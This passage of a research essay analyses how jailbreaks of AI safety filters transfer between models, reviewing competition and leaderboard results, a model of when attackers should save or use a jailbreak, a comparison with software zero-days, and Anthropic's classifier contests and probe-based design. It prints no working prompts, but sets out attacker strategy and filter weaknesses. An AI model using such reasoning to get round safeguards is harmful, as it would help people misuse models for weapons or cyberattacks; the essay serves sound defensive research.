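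The download figures are an unreliable guide to criminal use. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, and the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 19 million. It is a general-purpose model that its makers released without a content filter, and most people who downloaded it were presumably not criminals. Much of the use that Lin and colleagues could identify was erotic role-play.

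Open models preserve ways around filters much better than a list of jailbreaks does. Once somebody removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, every later user can use it without learning any jailbreaks, and the developer cannot repair the copies. Forum members in the Cambridge study were sharing old jailbreaks for open models because those models never change, but they complained that the models were slow, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse answers.

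Other criminals need only ordinary access. Most of the programming that Hughes and colleagues saw on the forums was generic, such as fixing errors or building a website, so there is no reason for a filter to block it. From January 2026, many forum members started using Claude for this kind of work, as legitimate programmers did. For tasks specific to hacking, members still relied mostly on ready-made scripts.

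Members also bought and sold accounts, to get premium models cheaply or to return after a ban. A resold account does not by itself get a blocked request past the filter, but the trade supplies fresh accounts to people who want to spread their probes across many.

The objection therefore removes much of the worry about everyday crime. Getting past a filter is worthwhile only if the filtered model is better at the task than the best unfiltered one, by enough to justify the cost of the jailbreak and the risk of losing the account. The difference is close to nothing for a phishing email, but it could be large for finding a new flaw in well-defended software or planning the hard steps in making a weapon. When it is large, sharing matters a great deal because it divides the cost. FAR.AI's minimum estimate for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is $14,000. At that price, a hundred people who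 shared one would pay $140 each, if it lasted long enough for all of them to use it.

The forum evidence provides little information about such cases. It ends two months before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and few people on open forums were attempting anything that needed such a capable model.

Attackers also gain less from jailbreaking a filtered model as open models improve. Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass had revealed little, and the test covered only the flaws in that report. But for those flaws, an attacker would have gained nothing by defeating Fable 5's filters. A jailbreak can therefore lose its value even if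 the company never repairs the filter. To stay ahead of the open models, an attacker then has to make the technique work on a newer filtered model.

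## Whether a technique found on one system works on another

The third premise is that techniques transfer, so someone who has got past one filter has a head start on the next. Most of the argument depends on this, because if every jailbreak worked only on the system where someone found it, practice on a consumer chatbot would threaten only that chatbot.

An attacker who moves to another system can bring a finished prompt or an idea for making new ones. Nearly all experiments test finished prompts, because researchers can run the same text on twenty models and count the successes. It is harder to measure whether an idea works on another system, though ideas are probably most of what a practised attacker has.

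### Why techniques might transfer, and why they might not

Many filters are built on the same open models. The four public filters compared in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) each started as a model from one of three families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral. Some commercial filters are also built on open models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that the Chinese security company Sangfor built on a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Two filters that began as the same model probably misread some of the same odd inputs, even after further training on different examples. Two products that use the same downloadable filter have the same gaps in that filter, which is one argument for keeping filter models private.

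Developers also draw on the same material. Sangfor added examples from public safety benchmarks to its training data, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques from open ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters from six developers with 1,445 prompts. All ten did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, and the filter with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects that the training data included the benchmarks. If so, a prompt unlike anything in the benchmarks would also be unlike the training data of many filters. But an accuracy figure for each filter doesn't show whether the same prompts got past all of them.

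A deeper reason for jailbreaks to transfer between models would be that models come to represent text in similar ways, including whatever makes a request look harmful. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on every model, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and counted it as successful if its best score was at least 0.5.

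They measured similarity using only harmless text. Each model read the same 10,000 ordinary prompts, and for each prompt the researchers recorded which 100 others the model represented most similarly. This produces a set of links for each model, *G* and *G*′, and the similarity of the two models is

|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

This is the number of links the models share, divided by the number of links that appear in either set. It is 1 if every prompt has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no prompt has any neighbour in common.

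For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Their measure is the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed there. No pair of very similar models had a low score, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. When the researchers trained models further to make them more alike, using no harmful answers, jailbreaks transferred better between them. Similarity therefore probably helps jailbreaks transfer, though they can also transfer between models that aren't very similar. The study covers only refusal behaviour, so it doesn't show whether two companies' safety classifiers are alike in the same way.

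Whether an attack transfers also depends on what it targets. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's input can work on other models, while attacks on its internal representations do not. People with black-box access can only attack the input, so any attack they find is of the kind that can transfer.

However, a technique has to get past every layer of the new system, and the layers differ. Two companies may train similar refusals into their models but write different rules for their classifiers. Protection also varies greatly between subjects on the same model. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that UK AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for less protected subjects.

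Retraining also stops techniques from working. Sangfor trained six successive versions of its filter, each on one more threat that had slipped past it between April and June 2026. The 40-fold difference UK AISI found in the time needed to break two models released six months apart seems to have a similar explanation. The testers broke the older model in ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, but the newer one took more than seven hours, so the public attack had presumably stopped working.

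### From one company's model to another's

The largest measurements come from two public competitions on a platform run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. Agents are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which produced the 60,000 exploits mentioned earlier. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks, covering 44 tasks, on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks when given one attack per task, and most broke them on nearly all tasks when given ten. The 19 included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which participants had not attacked in the competition. Models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses.

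Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured the direction of transfer. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two more. The results depended heavily on where an attack had first worked:

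| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to attack | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest to attack | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

An attack did not always work a second time, even on the model where it was found. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a second run was 50% or a little more in some cases, so 44% on a different company's model is close to the most one could expect. However, the top row is based on only 44 attacks.

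Across the whole set, the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 2.5% overstates transfer to Opus 4.5, because the set included the 44 attacks first found on that model. At least half of those worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes. The rate for attacks from other models was therefore at most about 1.7%.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on the most robust models also work on other models because they exploit deeper weaknesses that the models share. Selection could explain much of this pattern even without deeper shared weaknesses. If some attacks are stronger than others, only the strong ones get past a well-defended model, and those will also get past most weaker models.

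Either explanation weakens the claim that consumer filters in general train attackers. Prompts developed against a poorly defended chatbot mostly fail on a well-defended one, while a prompt that gets past the best-defended public model is useful almost everywhere. The risk therefore arises mainly when a company uses the strongest filters in a public product.

The competition is limited as evidence. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The competition also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. A filter against weapons questions is meant to solve a different problem, because the user is the attacker.

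### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI tested misuse filters directly by running the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The test used 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from 67 known techniques, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

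| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the tester's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 in cyber, Grok's weakest subject. All these prices assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's toolkit.

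The results are good evidence that attacks transfer between the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester wrote 500 attacks, and 385 and 231 add up to 616, so at least 116 must have been universal on both models, though perhaps in different subjects. The results show no sign of transfer to the two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 448 attacks that were universal on Grok 4.5 was universal on either.

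The gap between the tester's attacks and the random ones suggests that experience also carries over from one model to another. The tester chose techniques that usually work and didn't tailor them to any one model. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. On the other two models, the tester's attacks did no better than the random ones by this measure.

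Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. They think the underlying mechanism is what transfers. This fits what Shen and colleagues saw in 2023, when an update to GPT-3.5 disabled the popular prompts but not altered versions of them.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and left out any that adapt to the target's replies, which are more expensive but work better on strong filters. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5, yet UK AISI had found one within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. UK AISI also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How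 to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore withstood recycled attacks but not determined people working on them directly. The leaderboard doesn't show whether those people's techniques would work on other models, or how much the techniques owed to practice elsewhere.

The 75% threshold also hides partial successes. An attack that worked on half the requests would not count as a success in the table, although an attacker could build on it.

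When defences are this uneven, many attackers also don't need their techniques to transfer between systems. They can use the weaker system if it is good enough for the task, as they can with open models.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, some of those companies may not hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes don't clearly allow a researcher to report the same jailbreak elsewhere. One company can fix its filter while the jailbreak still works on a competitor's model. Anthropic's newer scheme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected companies.

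### From a weaker model to a stronger one

Within a company, whether a jailbreak also works on a stronger model depends first on whether that model has a new classifier. An Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic protects all three with its Constitutional Classifiers, and the study used the latest version of the biology classifier to judge every exchange. On 25 harmful biology requests, the automated search from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, whichever model was behind it. The next best all-round technique reached 84% on two of the three models. Most of the others rarely worked on any of the three.

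A technique that defeats a classifier can therefore still work when the same classifier protects a more capable model. This is the most straightforward way for public exposure to help an attacker, who can practise on the weaker model and then use the technique on the stronger one. The experiment does not show what would happen if the stronger model had a newly trained classifier.

Zhu and colleagues also found that such a move becomes more rewarding as models improve. Complicated jailbreaks distract a model and make its answers worse, but stronger models lose less. Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of mostly biological questions, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning, and about 2% under the automated search. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. These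 were multiple-choice questions, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on real projects. In a preliminary trial on a longer agent task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average.

The evidence on refusal behaviour is mixed. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed on Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. Attacks found on GPT-5 and Grok 4 did worse, so attacks seem to transfer better between models from the same company. But Sonnet 4.5 was also the second hardest model to attack, and attacks that worked on it may have done well on Opus 4.5 for that reason alone.

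Newer models are often harder to attack, as the shrinking number of working jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue suggested. Dziemian and colleagues' 2,679 attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

An update can also strengthen a model's defences in one subject but not in others. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the tester's attacks on Grok 4.3, and none among those on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3 or was worse. An attacker who had learnt to get biological help from Grok 4.3 would have had to find a new technique for Grok 4.5, though techniques for getting help with hacking would probably still have worked.

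### From an open filter to a private one

An attacker who practises on a downloadable filter still needs the finished technique to work on a private one. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and UK AISI, provides the closest measurement. On a set of plainly harmful requests, its attack succeeded 71% of the time when it could use feedback from the target system and 33% of the time when it had no prior contact with the target.

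The attack without feedback succeeded 33% of the time, a little under half the rate of the attack with feedback. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback, because the attacker without it had full access to a stand-in system instead. The target was an experimental set of filters around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, not a commercial product. A company's private classifier could differ much more from anything an attacker can download, which would lower the success rate.

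*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed on an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters got past four filters about 82% of the time on average. Two of the filters were versions of Meta's open Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's private moderation services. One of the OpenAI services let through the most prompts. But the prompts were developed on an open chat model, not an open filter, and OpenAI's moderation services are not the classifiers that screen weapons questions.

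Transfer from small open models to leading closed ones has a longer history. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes early experiments in which prompts developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and the first Claude. The summary of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast with Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan AI, refers to jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The summary doesn't include model names, dates or success rates, so it could refer to those early results or to more recent ones.

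Fredrikson's own competition data suggest the opposite for the best-defended models. He is a senior researcher on Dziemian and colleagues' study, in which attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The team published 95 of the Qwen attacks because those 95 hadn't worked on any closed model. Because they were selected this way, they don't give a transfer rate, but the table above shows that few attacks from Qwen worked on either of the two strongest Claude models.

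Open models may also matter less to attackers than they used to. In October 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argued that transfer was a major danger because no method with black-box access alone produced universal jailbreaks for large frontier models. The automated search published four months later produced universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers with only that access. An attacker with enough money can now work on the private filter directly instead of hoping that an open one resembles it.

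## Whether attackers use a technique at once or save it

The fourth premise is that a technique will still work when the stakes are high. That depends partly on the company, which may retrain its model or update its classifier, and partly on the attacker, who can use a good jailbreak straight away or keep it secret until a more capable model arrives. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, the July 2026 essay mentioned earlier, sets out a small mathematical model of this choice.

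### The timing model

The attacker has one strong jailbreak and can use it now or later. Waiting is risky because the jailbreak may stop working, but a later model could do more for the attacker. The model has three quantities, all in months:

- *D* is how long the attacker waits.
- *h* is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which the chance that it still works falls by half.
- *t* is the doubling time of model capability (not a classifier's threshold, as earlier).

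The chance that the jailbreak still works after the delay is 2^(−*D*/*h*). If it works, it is worth 1 + *D*/*t*, taking its value today as 1. A jailbreak that earns a criminal $100 today would therefore earn $200 after one doubling of capability and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the product:

*U*(*D*) = 2^(−*D*/*h*) × (1 + *D*/*t*)

The logarithm of *U* peaks at the same delay and is easier to work with. Its derivative is

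1/(*t* + *D*) − (ln 2)/*h*

The first term is the rate at which the prize grows, as a proportion of its current size, and it shrinks as the delay gets longer. The second is the rate at which the jailbreak decays, which never changes. Waiting pays until the two are equal, so the best delay is

*D*\* = max(0, *h*/ln 2 − *t*)

If a jailbreak's half-life *h* is constant, its average lifetime is *h*/ln 2. The attacker should therefore wait for the average lifetime minus one doubling time, or use the jailbreak at once if the doubling time is longer than the average lifetime.

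For *t*, the essay uses figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. The essay took the time horizon to double every 4.3 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows the best delay for each figure and its expected value compared with using the jailbreak at once.

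| Half-life | Best delay, *t* = 3.6 | Expected value | Best delay, *t* = 4.3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | none | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 1.02 | under a day | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 1.34 | 4.4 months | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 2.18 | 13.0 months | 1.90 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about 2.5 months using the newer doubling time, or about 3 months using the older one. The half-life matters much more than which doubling time is used.

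Waiting is also risky. With a six-month half-life, the attacker gives up a certain payoff of 1 for a 56% chance of a payoff of 2.4. With a 12-month half-life, the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by the time the attacker tries it. A criminal who needs money this month might reasonably refuse to wait in either case.

### How fast the prize grows

The doubling time is the most reliable number in the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the time horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would change the best delay by only 11 days. The error could be larger if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis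 could not test.

It is much less clear that the value to an attacker grows by the same amount with each doubling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty. For AI models, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes the steps were close to even. Current time horizons are far longer than that, so the finding is consistent with the model. But it concerns difficulty, and value to an attacker may not grow in the same way.

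METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are better evidence of a jailbreak's value for hacking than for making weapons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models can complete only far shorter tasks in real research, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the doubling time that matters to attackers were 7.2 months instead of 3.6, the best delay for a six-month half-life would fall to about six weeks, and waiting would add less than 2% to the expected value.

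The essay acknowledges that value might level off or grow faster than linearly. If it doubles every time capability doubles, the expected value is 2^(*D*/*t* − *D*/*h*). The attacker should then always wait a little longer if the half-life is longer than the doubling time, and act now if it is shorter. The five-month answer therefore comes from assuming linear growth.

For the most dangerous uses, a jailbreak's value may rise mostly in one jump. A jailbreak for help with a weapon is worth little while the model's help is poor, and a great deal once the model can solve the hard parts. An attacker who expects the model to reach that point in a year would wait even if the jailbreak had a six-month half-life, which would leave a 25% chance that it still worked. But the value may hardly grow at all if open models keep pace.

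### One attacker with one jailbreak

In the model, an attacker can use a jailbreak only once, but a real jailbreak may survive its first use. Suppose that using it gives it away with probability *b* and otherwise leaves it as secret as before. The attacker can then use it now and, if it remains secret, again at the best later date. If one use now is worth 1 and saving the jailbreak has an expected value of *U*\*, this is worth 1 + (1 − *b*)*U*\*, so saving is better only if *b* is greater than 1/*U*\*. With a six-month half-life and a doubling time of 3.6 months, *b* would have to be more than about three in four. With a 12-month half-life, it would have to be more than 46%.

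How risky a single use is depends on the company. The essay assumes that companies strengthen their filters when they discover an attack, but acknowledges that some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. If a company doesn't fix its filters, attackers can keep using the same jailbreak, so they don't need to save it.

Attackers also lose a technique if a rival who has it uses it carelessly. If the company were the only threat to the jailbreak, its half-life might be six months, and the same might be true if a rival were the only threat. With both, the half-life would be three months, and the best delay would drop from five months to about three weeks. The risk of arrest also shortens the best delay. The technique lasts longest if all the rivals wait, but each has a reason to use it slightly before the others.

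A team that can find a new jailbreak within hours, as UK AISI's testers did in *State of Jailbreaks*, has little reason to save an old one. Saving makes more sense against filters that take a lot of work to break, such as those on Claude Fable 5.

Some dangerous groups also want help now, so they use jailbreaks instead of saving them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, refers to research by Cambridge academics on Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The research found that the group was using language models to develop explosives and training its cells to jailbreak the models.

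### How long jailbreaks last

The model depends on a technique's half-life, and the best data for estimating it are old and concern public prompts. When Shen and colleagues retested 55 popular prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time. If we count those prompts as no longer working, the half-life was a little under three months measured from the June version, or about four and a half months measured from the March version. At today's doubling time, half-lives like these would justify an attacker waiting between about a week and three months.

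But most of the attacks that stopped working did so after a single update. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a set of attacks every two weeks and found a similar pattern. Nearly all of them became less effective on GPT-3.5 after one update in February 2024. Three automated methods remained fairly effective through the updates, and results on GPT-4 were steadier. The votes in *JailbreaksOverTime* also show different prompts becoming the most popular during 2023, but a prompt can lose popularity to a better one while it still works.

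More recent evidence suggests that shared jailbreaks have shorter lives. Forum members in Hughes and colleagues' study said they usually last a week at most. If a technique has a half-life of a week, an attacker never gains by saving it. But these jailbreaks had been posted, which helps the company find them. A secret technique should last longer, but nobody can measure how long from public data.

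The share of jailbreaks that survive a change of model may vary widely. If the 91 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 were all among the 130 that had worked on Opus 4.7, 70% survived that change. For the change to Fable 5, which 0DIN did not finish testing, the survival rate could be as low as 12%. Under the essay's assumptions, a model that arrives one doubling later is worth twice as much to the attacker, so waiting for it is worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than an even chance of surviving. On these figures, waiting might have been worthwhile for Opus 4.8 but not for Fable 5.

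The half-life may not be constant, because companies tend to put their strongest new filters on their most dangerous new models, so a jailbreak is most likely to fail just when it becomes most valuable. More capable models may also be harder to jailbreak. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) had one model try to jailbreak another in more than 500 pairings, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But the attacking models wrote new prompts instead of reusing saved ones, and an attacker can also get a better model to help. UK AISI's researcher thinks that effort and investment, not more intelligent models, have driven most of the improvement in defences so far. If that is right, a jailbreak's lifetime depends mainly on how much effort and money the company puts into stopping it.

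### The comparison with software exploits

Attackers have saved software exploits for decades. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and the flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker has not released a fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016.

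The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws they used became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A constant half-life fits these figures fairly well. With an average of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter would last less than two years and a quarter at least 9.6 years, so only the shortest-lived exploits ended sooner than predicted. If jailbreaks lasted as long, attackers following the essay's rule would save them for more than six and a half years.

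Other people rarely found the same flaws. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, 0.9% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. These figures leave out any flaw that a second group found and also kept secret. Ablon, presenting the results at a security conference, cautioned that they apply only to similar collections. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that one exploit seller disputed the lifetimes and put the average closer to one year. Even a one-year average would justify saving a jailbreak for about eight months.

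The study also shows that people do save exploits. One group of exploit developers estimated that half its exploits stayed unused, and some buyers paid developers to hold exploits for later. But Ablon and Bogart advise attackers to rely on any particular zero-day mostly for short-term plans, and to keep a few others in reserve. The same reasoning would apply to jailbreaks. With a six-month half-life, one jailbreak has a 25% chance of lasting a year. An attacker with five has a 76% chance that at least one lasts that long, if they fail independently. They may not fail independently, since one update to GPT-3.5 disabled most of the popular prompts together.

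Jailbreaks probably stop working much sooner than software exploits do. The exploit developers said that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers had changed the code, usually without looking for the flaw. AI companies replace their models every few months and can update a classifier for all the users of their own apps at once, whereas old software may run for years on machines that nobody updates.

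The developers did not think that a customer's use of an exploit had ever revealed it, though they had little means of knowing. Using a jailbreak is riskier than using an exploit because every request passes through the company's servers. Storing a jailbreak is also riskier, because the owner of an exploit can test it privately on a copy of the program, while the owner of a jailbreak for a closed model can find out whether it still works only by sending it to the company. The greater risk of exposure on first use is a reason to save a jailbreak, but its shorter lifetime is a reason to use it now.

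### What the public traffic leaves out

If skilled attackers do save their techniques, they could use them against later, more capable models, and the attacks that companies see in the meantime are weaker than the ones attackers have. Creo and colleagues saw no rise in the complexity of users' jailbreak attempts, but their data would look the same if the best attackers were holding back. Tests built from known techniques, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, would also miss the saved ones.

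The essay's rule gives a rough size for the hidden stock. Suppose patient attackers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, each with a six-month half-life, and save each one for five months. At any moment they would hold almost four months' worth of working jailbreaks. But 44% of their jailbreaks would stop working before they used them, so saving spares the company some attacks.

The essay gives no example of a jailbreak being saved for later use. Its claim that some well-funded groups are "reasonably likely" to be stockpiling them rests on the analogy with software. Pliny held back a technique to disclose it privately, which shows that people do keep jailbreaks to themselves, but disclosure would give the company a chance to repair the filter before an attacker used the technique.

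The essay also describes a second hidden group: capable hackers who don't bother with jailbreaks yet because the models are too weak to help them. They could appear suddenly when a stronger model comes out, and the company would have seen no sign of them in past traffic. But they would not have learned from consumer filters, because they would not have practised on them. Their arrival would be a reason to doubt a filter's record of success, but it would not be evidence that exposing the filter to the public had taught attackers to beat it.

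Attackers who practise usually leave some trace. Unless they developed a jailbreak entirely on open models, they had to try it on the company's system at least once, probably after many failures, and those requests may still be in its logs. A company could also look for saved techniques after each launch by testing the new attacks it sees against the previous model. If many of them also work on that model but nobody had used them before, attackers may have been saving them, or may have only recently discovered them.

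## What defenders learn from the same public use

The fifth premise is that attackers gain more from exposure than defenders do. The company starts with a large advantage because it can read every user's attempts, including the failures, while most attackers see only their own. To use that advantage, the company has to notice an attack, work out what went wrong and repair the filter before the technique does much harm.

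### Two contests

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company has published tests of the same kind of filter since 2024. That year it offered a bounty for breaking a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, about 16 hours each, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so the result showed only that a company can build a very strong filter if it accepts refusing almost half of its customers' requests.

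In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version with far fewer false alarms to the public for a week, in a challenge run with HackerOne, which manages reward programmes for security researchers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants, an average of roughly 900 each. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four teams passed all eight and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another a nearly universal one, and the other two needed different jailbreaks for different levels.

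Anthropic paid $55,000 and got a record of 300,000 attempts to get through its filter, including several ways that worked. The participants learnt something too, although most of them won no prize.

These contests differ from ordinary public use because entrants had a reason to report successful attacks, and they were attacking a demonstration that no customer relied on. A company could hold the same contest, with invited entrants, for a filter that it never puts in a consumer product. What Anthropic learnt from its contests therefore gives companies a good reason to pay attackers, but little reason to expose a filter to everybody.

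### The second-generation classifiers

After more testing, Cunningham and colleagues identified two broad weaknesses in these classifiers, which they call reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Some of the successful approaches that HackerOne lists from the challenge seem to belong to the second group, so the public had probably given the company an early warning. Such attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that damaged the answers less.

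The system Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple classifier. At each token, it multiplies the numbers inside the model by weights learnt in training and adds up the results to get a score. The model has to calculate those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, they estimate the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

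If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It then combines the two scores, *z*:

*z*final = 0.55 *z*probe + 0.45 *z*classifier

The first stage can be overcautious because a false alarm there leads to a second check, which the user never sees. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on were therefore allowed.

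Combining the scores also makes the system harder to fool, because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens so that a mistakenly high score on one token would not cut off a harmless answer.

The researchers tested three systems before the final one. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

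| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, while the first published classifiers added 23.7%. It also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, though they fell by only about a third compared with the previous-generation system in the table.

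The gain in strength is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious attack took 30 hours to find. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such attacks. If attacks turn up at random, the chance of seeing one or none at that rate is still 12%. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Even that comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

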